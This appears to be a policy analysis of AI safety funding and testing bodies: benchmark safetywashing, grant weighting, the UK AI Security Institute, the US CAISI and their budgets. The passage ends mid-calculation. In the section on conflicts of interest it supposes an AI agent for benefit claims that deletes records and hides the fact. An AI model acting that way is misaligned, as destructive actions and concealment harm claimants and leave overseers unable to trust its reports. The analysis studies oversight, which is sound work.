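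Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined closely tracked general capability. This makes it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They point out that grant applicants have a reason to do this when a funder offers money for safety.

The results from Ren and colleagues are limited evidence about whether safety research also makes models more capable. More capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but a project that raises TruthfulQA scores need not make models more capable. For example, a filter that blocked a list of well-known myths would raise the score without improving the model's capabilities. The correlation is better evidence about which problems would be neglected without public funding. If companies will improve the score anyway by building stronger models, public funding has less to add. Ren and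 colleagues advise researchers to prefer problems that will persist.

Biosecurity looks like one of those problems, because the danger grows with capability. Its negative correlation was almost inevitable, since a model scores as safer on the test when it knows less. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes more generally that safety tests measure a model's potential for harm, so GPT-5 may do worse than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon.

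### Later tests of the tests

Researchers have since found that the labels on safety tests don't reliably show what the tests measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. One measure of bias, accuracy on the BBQ question set, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Companies often report this score as their only bias result for new commercial models.

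Wang, Han and colleagues examined four safety tests for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. The link between R-Judge results and capability depended on the measure used. Models with more general knowledge did better on a score that averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 0.71), but they were hardly better at recognising the safe ones (0.16).

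The same researchers nearly reported a false pattern. Models that did well at recognising safe behaviour seemed to do badly at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A grant panel that relied on a handful of models could easily mistake such a pattern for a real one.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced the agents' vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict. This is encouraging for funders because it means at least some safety work achieves something that ordinary progress does not.

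*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stayed below a set limit. The rule is attractive because applicants could not satisfy it just by using the word "safety". But the later studies show that the correlation changes with the metric and the models used, so an applicant could choose whichever gave the lowest figure. A purely theoretical project might have no score to correlate with capability.

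NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy. Applicants also had to define the safety property they wanted and explain how they would check it. Because the rule is in words, reviewers can apply it to a theory that has no test scores, but they have to judge for themselves what counts as a by-product. A sensible panel would ask for both an explanation and, where possible, the correlations on several tests that the applicant did not choose.

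### Three proposals under different weights

Suppose three teams apply for the same grant. The hallucination team wants to make chatbots invent fewer facts. The theory team wants to prove when training will produce a system that keeps to its designers' aims. The biosecurity team wants to measure how much models would help someone plan a biological attack. A panel marks each proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 is always the most favorable to the applicant. The marks are hypothetical.

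| Criterion | Hallucinations | Alignment theory | Biological misuse tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Neglect by companies | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of progress | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Need for government access | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Little effect on capability | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The hallucination team's problem gets a low mark for neglect because every company that sells a chatbot wants to solve it. The theory team may never prove anything useful about a real system. The biosecurity team could probably produce results within a year, but companies already do some of this testing.

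The panel multiplies each mark by its criterion's weight and adds the results to get a total. The weights sum to 100%.

| Weights | Hallucinations | Alignment theory | Biological misuse tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each criterion | 2.00 | 3.40 | **4.00** |
| Nothing for government access, 25% for each of the others | 2.25 | **4.00** | 3.75 |
| 80% for chance of progress, 5% for each of the others | **4.25** | 2.35 | 4.00 |

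Each proposal ranks first under one set of weights, but some of those weights are harder to justify than others. If the panel divides the remaining weight equally, hallucination research ranks first only when the chance of progress has more than about 73% of the weight. A minister who wants results before an election might choose such weights, but they are hard to defend as a way to reduce risk. Theory ranks above the biological tests only when government access has less than about 6% of the weight.

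How the panel combines the marks also matters. If it multiplied size by chance of progress, as O'Brien and colleagues did with similar criteria, the biological tests would get 16 and the other two proposals 10 each. Multiplication makes more sense for these two criteria, because research on a huge risk does no good if it fails. With addition, a hopeless project can still win because the problem it addresses is large.

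The choice between theory and biological tests depends mainly on the need for government access. Unlike the other criteria, this need is a reason for government staff to do the work but doesn't make the work more valuable. A government that both employs researchers and awards grants can therefore give access a high weight when it plans its own laboratory and none when it judges outside applications. With the marks above, its own staff would run the biological tests and the theory team would get the grant.

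## How a national AI task force is set up

A government that wants its own staff to test AI models has to give them an organisation to work in. Britain has set up two AI task forces since 2023, and ministers modelled both on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic. The United States put its testers inside an agency that writes technical standards. Five features largely determine what such a body can do:

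1. A clear aim, so that staff know what to work on and outsiders can see whether they are succeeding.
2. Authority over other departments, which may control money, data or permissions that the body needs.
3. Freedom to hire and spend, because civil service procedures are slow and AI researchers are expensive.
4. Access to company models, preferably before the public gets them.
5. Legal permanence, meaning that a law establishes the body and ministers cannot abolish it on their own.

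### The Vaccine Taskforce

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, an investor in new medicines, chaired it and reported directly to the Prime Minister, although the unit belonged to the business department.

Coleman and Lawrence give several reasons for its success. Its aims were measurable, such as delivering a certain number of doses by a certain date. It could act across several departments, had its own budget and could get ministers' approval quickly. It could also take risks as a venture capital firm does, making bets quickly and expecting some to fail. In 2020 it made deals for several vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

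The unit easily got access to companies because manufacturers wanted the orders. It had no permanent legal status, but hardly needed it because its job was temporary. Ministers closed it in 2022 and passed the remaining work to other bodies.

Coleman and Lawrence want the newer AI task force to get similar powers. But the vaccine unit had advantages that an AI body cannot copy, the most important being that doses can be counted. If a government orders 60 million doses for June and 45 million arrive, everyone can see the shortfall. If a government laboratory finds a flaw in a model, the developer repairs it, and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the repair prevented one. Ministers could judge the laboratory by the number of tests it runs, but that would give it a reason to run a lot of easy ones.

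The Vaccine Taskforce could also take financial risks because a separate body, the medicines regulator, decided whether a vaccine was safe. No company could supply a vaccine in Britain without the regulator's permission. AISI's role is somewhat like the regulator's, in that it examines the product, but it cannot stop a release. Unlike the Taskforce, it also has no purchase orders to offer. It offers developers free expert testing, which they can decline.

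### AISI under four names

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its design changed more in its first seven months than in the next two and a half years.

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI task force, 2023 | AISI, up to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
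| Aim | Vaccines bought and doses delivered by a date | Safety, adoption and national capability | Testing and research on safety and security |
| Authority over departments | Strong | A chair who reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary | Advice and personal links |
| Hiring and spending | Separate budget, fast approval | Separate budget, outside experts | Separate budget, more than 100 technical staff |
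| Access to companies | Companies wanted its orders | Promises of early access | Voluntary, and interrupted in June 2026 |
| Legal permanence | None | None | None |

The aim improved most, because the institute's staff no longer had to promote the technology they were checking for faults. The 2025 renaming narrowed the aim again, but no version of it set a target as definite as a number of doses.

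AISI has had influence in government, though it has had no power to give other departments orders. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, describes how AISI contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer is a news site whose main funder also pays for AI safety research. In September 2025 AISI appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so she advised Downing Street with first-hand knowledge of the test results.

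An arrangement like that can end when one person leaves. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government promised to appoint another adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

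Some evidence suggests that companies find AISI's voluntary tests useful. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that its American counterpart found. AISI lost access to new American models for parts of 2026 when the US government intervened. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October AISI was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

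No act of Parliament established AISI, so ministers could change its name and aims by announcement. In July 2026 a new prime minister moved it to a different department, also by announcement.

### The second AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on his first day in office in July 2026. Rishi Sunak had created DSIT three years earlier, and AISI had been part of it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where DSIT's work went. The business department took science and innovation, and the culture department took telecoms, the rest of online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments, took over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The government said technology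 should not have its own department because it is the foundation of every industry and public service.

Two days later the government announced a new AI Taskforce in the same central office as AISI. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" as directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy. Ministers wanted it to transform public services and bring growth to the whole country. They mentioned AISI's move and a general wish to "secure our country", but did not assign the Taskforce any safety research.

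Lord Vallance chairs the task force. The Cabinet Office called him best known for leading the Vaccine Taskforce, which overstates his role. He helped set it up while he was the government's chief scientific adviser, but Bingham chaired it. According to Coleman and Lawrence, the new task force is headed by Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, so at least one senior person in it knows the safety work well.

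The new body has little in common with the vaccine unit except its closeness to the Prime Minister. Ministers set no target or deadline comparable to a number of doses by June, and Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* noted that they gave few details of its remit. Ministers had praised the vaccine unit for its "clear accountability to the Prime Minister", but the new body's reporting lines are complicated. Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, while the task force reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who also leads it.

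Coleman and Lawrence wanted the task force to have powers of direction, which would let it order another department to act. They had in mind the energy and housing ministries, which can delay data centres by being slow with grid connections and planning permission. They also wanted a separate budget and permission to fund projects that might fail. The July announcements included none of these powers. Without them, the task force has to persuade other departments or ask the Prime Minister to overrule them, which it can't do often.

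### The dispute over abolishing DSIT

Supporters of the change thought a separate science ministry made it harder to match research to the needs of industry. They also thought a larger department might win more money for science, because its minister would be more powerful. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* gives both arguments, along with the fear that science would become an afterthought in a larger department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, a think tank, listed DSIT's problems as low morale, slow progress and "perpetual restructuring". The last of these is a weak reason to restructure again, but the low morale and slow progress suggest that DSIT was not working as well as some of its defenders claimed.

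AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. Raconteur quotes both, and cites the Institute for Government's estimate that each new department costs at least £15 million at the start and far more in lost productivity. One consultant told Ball not to expect any work to get done before September or October. A delay of two or three months matters more in frontier AI than in most policy areas, because a new model can appear in that time and AISI's researchers can easily find jobs at AI companies if they get tired of waiting.

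Critics also objected that the government had scattered AI policy. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, pointed out that the culture department would run the state's AI incubator, the business department would oversee AI adoption and preparedness, and the centre of government would have AISI and the task force. The Cabinet Office and the business department would share control of the Sovereign AI Fund. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, feared that departments taking on DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it proper attention.

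This criticism applies more strongly to AI policy in general than to AISI. Ball argues that the Government Digital Service succeeded in its early years because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate, and that the service will be weaker in the culture department. By the same reasoning, AISI should gain from moving in the opposite direction. It kept its staff together and came closer to people who can act on its findings.

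AISI continued to work after the move. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release in September, and in October ministers asked it to work with the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre to develop responses to incidents involving AI agents. These examples don't show how much work the reorganisation delayed or how many people left because of it.

The move also did not give AISI power over developers. Narayan said in October that companies should not release systems whose risks they could not control, and promised to legislate where necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

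### The American centre inside a standards agency

The closest American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and said that innovators would no longer be limited by "censorship and regulations", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.

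The centre has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST develops ways to measure things and helps industry agree on standards, most of which are voluntary. It is a sensible place for people who design tests, but it has little experience of compelling companies to act.

Under the remit published as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed support for the spread of AI through the American economy first among CAISI's five areas of work, none of which was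 safety as such. Britain had separated testing from promotion in 2023, but in 2026 it brought them closer again by putting AISI in the same office as a task force for growth.

CAISI has some excellent staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who advised the British task force in 2023. But the leading AI companies and the rest of the federal government have no legal duty to follow its advice, and Transformer puts its headcount at less than a third of AISI's.

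Its position weakened in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, the Commerce Department's choice to lead it, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was feuding with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Since then, the head of NIST has also held the job.

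In the spring, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The White House then told CAISI to take down the announcement. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving CAISI's power.

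The halt was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), issued on 8 July, judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. NIST also published a joint evaluation by CAISI and AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on its draft methods for measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) is therefore too broad in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", although an assessment of a Chinese competitor is unlikely to embarrass an American developer or the White House.

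CAISI also had little say in the June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though the order legally came from its parent department. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but Transformer found that the test results had less influence than a contest among senior people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

### Bills to move the centre or write it into law

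No law requires the centre to exist, so a president could close it. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew two amendments, one to raise the centre's authorised funding and one to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. He thought the funding was too low but admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee also voted 29–0 to give a legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing programme for researchers.

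The bill calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with finding fault in profitable models. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security secrets, which would help with weapons-related tests, but it would probably publish less.

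Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would have to hire a licensed auditor, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The bill would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats thought the override was too broad, which made the bill very unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

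The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the prospects for both bills. Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate. Any bill not enacted when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in committees with Democratic chairs. A unanimous committee vote is a good sign for the simpler bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was unclear what form Democratic action on AI would take. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

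### Closeness to power and independence

A testing body near the head of government can get its warnings heard, while one further away may find it easier to publish results that ministers dislike. CAISI had neither advantage in 2026. It was a small unit within an agency of a government department, too far from the president to influence the decision on Mythos, but the White House could still remove its director within a week and stop its reports.

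More recently, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that the centre will get more attention and perhaps money. The critics have better evidence, because the White House has already stopped reports, while the extra money is still only a hope. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who changed a finding.

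The British experience is more encouraging. For some time AISI had a direct link to Downing Street through Leung, and it still published its results and told companies about flaws in their models. A testing body can therefore be close to the government and still report what it finds, at least when the government wants to hear from it.

However, AISI's new position creates a conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible both for getting civil servants to use AI and for the institute that looks for dangers in it. Suppose the task force wants to give every department an AI agent to handle benefit claims, and AISI finds that the agent sometimes deletes records and hides the fact. The same office would have to decide whether to delay its own project and whether to tell the public why. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be better to agree on rules for publication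 before it does.

Putting CAISI into law would help. Transformer argues that it would shield the centre from political pressure and help it attract staff, and it would certainly make the centre harder to abolish. But a law that said only that the centre must exist would not have saved Burns's job or prevented the June halt. To prevent such events, Congress would have to limit the reasons for dismissing the director and require the centre to publish its assessments, except for dangerous details. AISI would need the same two protections, and could have both without moving again.

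### Speed and accountability

The Vaccine Taskforce moved quickly because ministers approved its spending quickly, and people could still hold it to account by counting the doses. An AI safety body needs similar speed to hire researchers and buy computing power before a model is out of date. Since nobody can count the harm it prevents, outsiders need to see its methods and results. AISI's six-day turnaround on the first Mythos model shows that providing these need not take long.

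The American government also acted fast that summer but explained much less. In an executive order of 2 June, the administration asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, and left officials to design the testing scheme. In August five Democratic senators called the administration's approach to restricting models "ad hoc and unpredictable". They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice, and asked for a framework in law, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports. The administration had finished its voluntary framework by then but had not made its contents public. It declined to release key documents even after agreeing to a settlement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration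 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Trump has since set up his own task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Under its reported charter, it will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Trahan's objection that the force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. The deadline gives the force a clearer task than Britain's second AI Taskforce has, but its report will be useful to others only if the president publishes it.

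A tester who finds a way to make a model attack a power station should tell the developer and keep the method from the public. The same secrecy is not justified for the rules under which companies submit their models, because attackers could not use those rules and developers need them to plan a release.

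## Budgets, grants and company contributions

British ministers announced £100 million for the first AI task force in 2023, £240 million for AISI in 2025, and another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. The three sums cover different periods and partly different work. The £240 million gave AISI slightly less per year than it already had.

### How to read a funding announcement

AISI's £240 million covers four years, while the House bill that would write CAISI into American law would provide $20 million a year. At about $1.34 to the pound, AISI's annual funding is about four times as large. Comparing its four-year total with CAISI's annual figure would make it appear about 16 times as large.

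The same money can also appear in several announcements. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so adding the two figures counts the £240 million twice. A minister can mention it again when the department publishes its detailed budget and when the first grants go out.

Companies often contribute credits instead of cash. A credit lets the holder use a company's models or computers up to a stated value, usually at the company's own prices, but the holder cannot use it to pay for other things, such as a biologist's salary.

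A rough correction for all three problems is:

new cash per year = (announced total − money already promised − credits) ÷ number of years

If a minister announces £300 million for AI safety over five years, but £100 million of it was already in last year's budget and £80 million is computing credits, the new cash is £120 million, or £24 million a year.

Even this figure is only a plan, since DSIT (2025) described its research budgets to 2030 as a guide and kept the right to move money between years or away from programmes that perform poorly.

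### AISI's budget to 2030

The original £100 million is the hardest sum to interpret. The UK government called it "initial start-up funding" but did not say what period it covered. It was also never purely a safety budget, because ministers meant to spend some of it on infrastructure and on AI for public services.

When the task force became an institute in November 2023, the UK government promised to repeat the institute's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. The paper with this promise did not state the 2024–25 amount. If it was £50 million, AISI could already expect £200 million over four years, and only £40 million of the later £240 million was new. But a Conservative government had made the promise, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 could have dropped it.

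DSIT's plan gives AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26. Over the same period, the budget of UKRI, the main public research funder, rises by 13%, and that of ARIA, an agency for high-risk research, more than doubles. According to a footnote, AISI's money is to "maintain current operations". The plan was cautious for an institute that has to keep testing more capable models and compete with AI companies for staff.

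The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised "£66m in funding per financial year", which matches its budget for 2025/26 but is more than planned for later years. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. A private laboratory with the same cash would have to rent its computers, so AISI's budget understates its resources.

AISI's actual spending is harder to find. DSIT (2026) confirmed the £240 million as "continued investment" in its annual report. But the report's overview chart, which divides £15.5 billion of spending among agencies and types of work, has no separate entry for AISI. AISI was a directorate inside the department rather than a separate public body, so larger totals can easily obscure its spending.

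The £120 million announced in October 2026 is probably new money. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, a trade body for technology companies, distinguished new money for AI security from existing money that the government had repackaged for quantum computing. techUK had asked for more AISI funding, so it had some reason to welcome the result, but little reason to invent that distinction.

HM Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although the same statement promised the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". If AISI gets the money in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the money has to last ten years, the increase is only £12 million a year. Should AISI spend all of it by March 2030, the total for the five years from April 2025 will be:

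£66 million + £240 million + £120 million = £426 million

That averages about £85 million a year. The figure excludes the £100 million from 2023 because some of it was for other purposes.

The label on a funding package can also mislead. techUK counted more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives" in the October Budget, 29% of it for AISI. Most of the rest was for using AI to defend against hackers and diseases, which may protect the public but does not fund research into whether AI systems can be controlled.

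### CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan, split across two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out and the borrower normally has to repay it.

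The loan explains why comparisons between CAISI's funding and that of Britain's AISI differ. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which is consistent with comparing £66 million to $15 million. The ratio is eight if the comparison uses AISI's lower budget for 2026/27 and counts only CAISI's appropriation.

The House bill would double CAISI's regular funding to $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, expects the centre to need closer to $100 million, the figure in his draft of the Great American AI Act. When he withdrew his amendment to raise the funding, he cited uncertainty about the right amount. Transformer's sources said he withdrew it because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI. Both accounts may be true. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that,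 with $20 million, the centre could do roughly what it does now, but a little better.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte that the centre could use more resources, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. His support does not commit Congress to providing them, and neither would passing the bill, because American law separates authorisation, which permits spending up to a certain amount, from appropriation, which provides the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the bill that covers CAISI's parent department, was still a committee draft on 12 November. Fiscal 2027 had begun six weeks earlier, so CAISI was operating before Congress had settled its budget for the year.

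| Programme | Official sum | Per year | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 to March 2030 | £240 million | £60 million | A plan; public computing is extra |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | Unknown | No period announced |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $10 million (£7.5 million) | Leaves out the loan |
| CAISI, under the House bill | $20 million a year | $20 million (£15 million) | Not yet law, and needs an appropriation |
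| EU share of OpenEuroLLM | €20.6 million | €6.9 million | Pays for building language models, not for testing them |

The European figure is the least comparable, because OpenEuroLLM is not a safety programme. The CAISI figures leave out other American spending on safety. The NSF's 2023 programme on safe learning systems, for example, offered as much funding as two years of CAISI's appropriations. The Canadian and Australian safety institutes pay into the Alignment Project, but the announcements give a separate amount only for OpenAI's contribution.

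### The Alignment Project from application to award

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million. It now lists sixteen funders, including public bodies in three countries, philanthropic funds, and four companies that build AI or sell the computing it needs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. UKRI and ARIA are among the sixteen, so a total for British spending on AI safety that adds the fund's budget to theirs would count their contributions twice.

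According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), teams in the first round had until 10 September to send a short expression of interest and would hear a week later whether they had passed. Those who passed had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor. The institute aimed to give final decisions three to five weeks after that.

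The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 1 in 13. Expert reviewers assessed the applications, and a board moderated their judgements. If AISI kept to its timetable, it rejected about 700 teams within a week. Reviewers can spot ineligible proposals that fast, but they are more likely to miss a good idea explained badly by an economist or biologist new to the field, and the fund particularly wanted such newcomers.

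The research sponsors should have helped with this problem for the applicants who got through. They also create a small problem, because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. The final decision is safer with reviewers who did not work on any of the proposals.

Dividing the money by the number of awards gives:

£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000

The average grant would employ two researchers for three years, at a full cost of £75,000 a year each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so few were close to the average. The average may also overstate the cash awarded, since the project offers computing credits and investment from private funders as well as grants.

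It is also unclear whether the £27 million was all for the first round. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as "available" and promised a second round that summer. AISI later wrote on the project's website that the first round had awarded over £27 million and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. If some of the February money was for the second round, the first 60 teams received less than £450,000 each on average. If they received all of it, a second round needed new contributions, which may be why it did not open, though AISI gave no reason on the site.

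The change matters most to the 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded. Their proposals were good enough to develop further, and an official announcement gave them reason to expect another chance within months. A university can't pay a researcher with funding that has only been announced, so some of these people have probably moved to other work. A smaller fund that opened every year might keep more of them in the field than one large round that may not be repeated.

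### Systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund

AISI's two earlier schemes were much smaller. Ministers announced its Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024, with up to £8.5 million for research on helping society cope with AI, for example by adapting infrastructure. Unlike alignment research, which focuses on the model itself, this work focuses on the systems that use it, such as hospitals or power grids. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the first phase had only £4 million, for about 20 projects. The rest was for later phases.

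The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million for work on narrower problems, such as preventing misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, each project could receive up to £200,000 and would get a decision within 12 weeks.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
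| Money | £8.5 million, £4 million of it in the first phase | £5 million | £27 million |
| Projects | About 20 in the first phase | At least 25 if the fund spent everything | 60 |
| Size of grant | About £200,000 on average | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Source of money | Public | Public | Public, company and philanthropic |

A grant of £200,000 suits a team that wants to test one safeguard, but is too small for one that needs several specialists for three years or a lot of computing power. The Alignment Project could make larger grants partly because other funders joined it. The two smaller schemes did not depend on any AI company's goodwill, so they were better suited to research that developers might find embarrassing.

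Applicants for the systemic grants also had to be in the UK, though ministers encouraged them to work with people abroad. The Alignment Project's 60 awards went to teams in eight countries. Favouring domestic researchers is easier to defend to British taxpayers, but a proof that an AI system will obey its designers is just as useful if it comes from another country.

### OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project

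OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the money that new partners added in February. Its contribution pays for 12 projects at the average grant size.

OpenAI argued that no single organisation can make artificial general intelligence safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading laboratories. The argument is sound and also convenient for OpenAI, which gets useful research and a place in a government announcement for a very small part of its spending. According to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*, the company said its money would affect how many projects the fund could support, but not which ones it chose.

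### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Company contributions have a much larger role in the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. The lab will use advanced AI to detect new diseases earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes backing of "up to £300mn", of which £100 million is public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also help, but without a stated sum. The document gives no spending period for any of this backing.

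The Treasury stated clearly that the companies' £200 million consisted of credits. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported it simply as "up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic", next to the government's £100 million. A reader could easily conclude that the companies were paying two-thirds of the cost.

The real cost to them is probably much lower. Suppose the lab uses half the credits, and that each £1 of credit costs the companies 40p in electricity and chips. They then give up:

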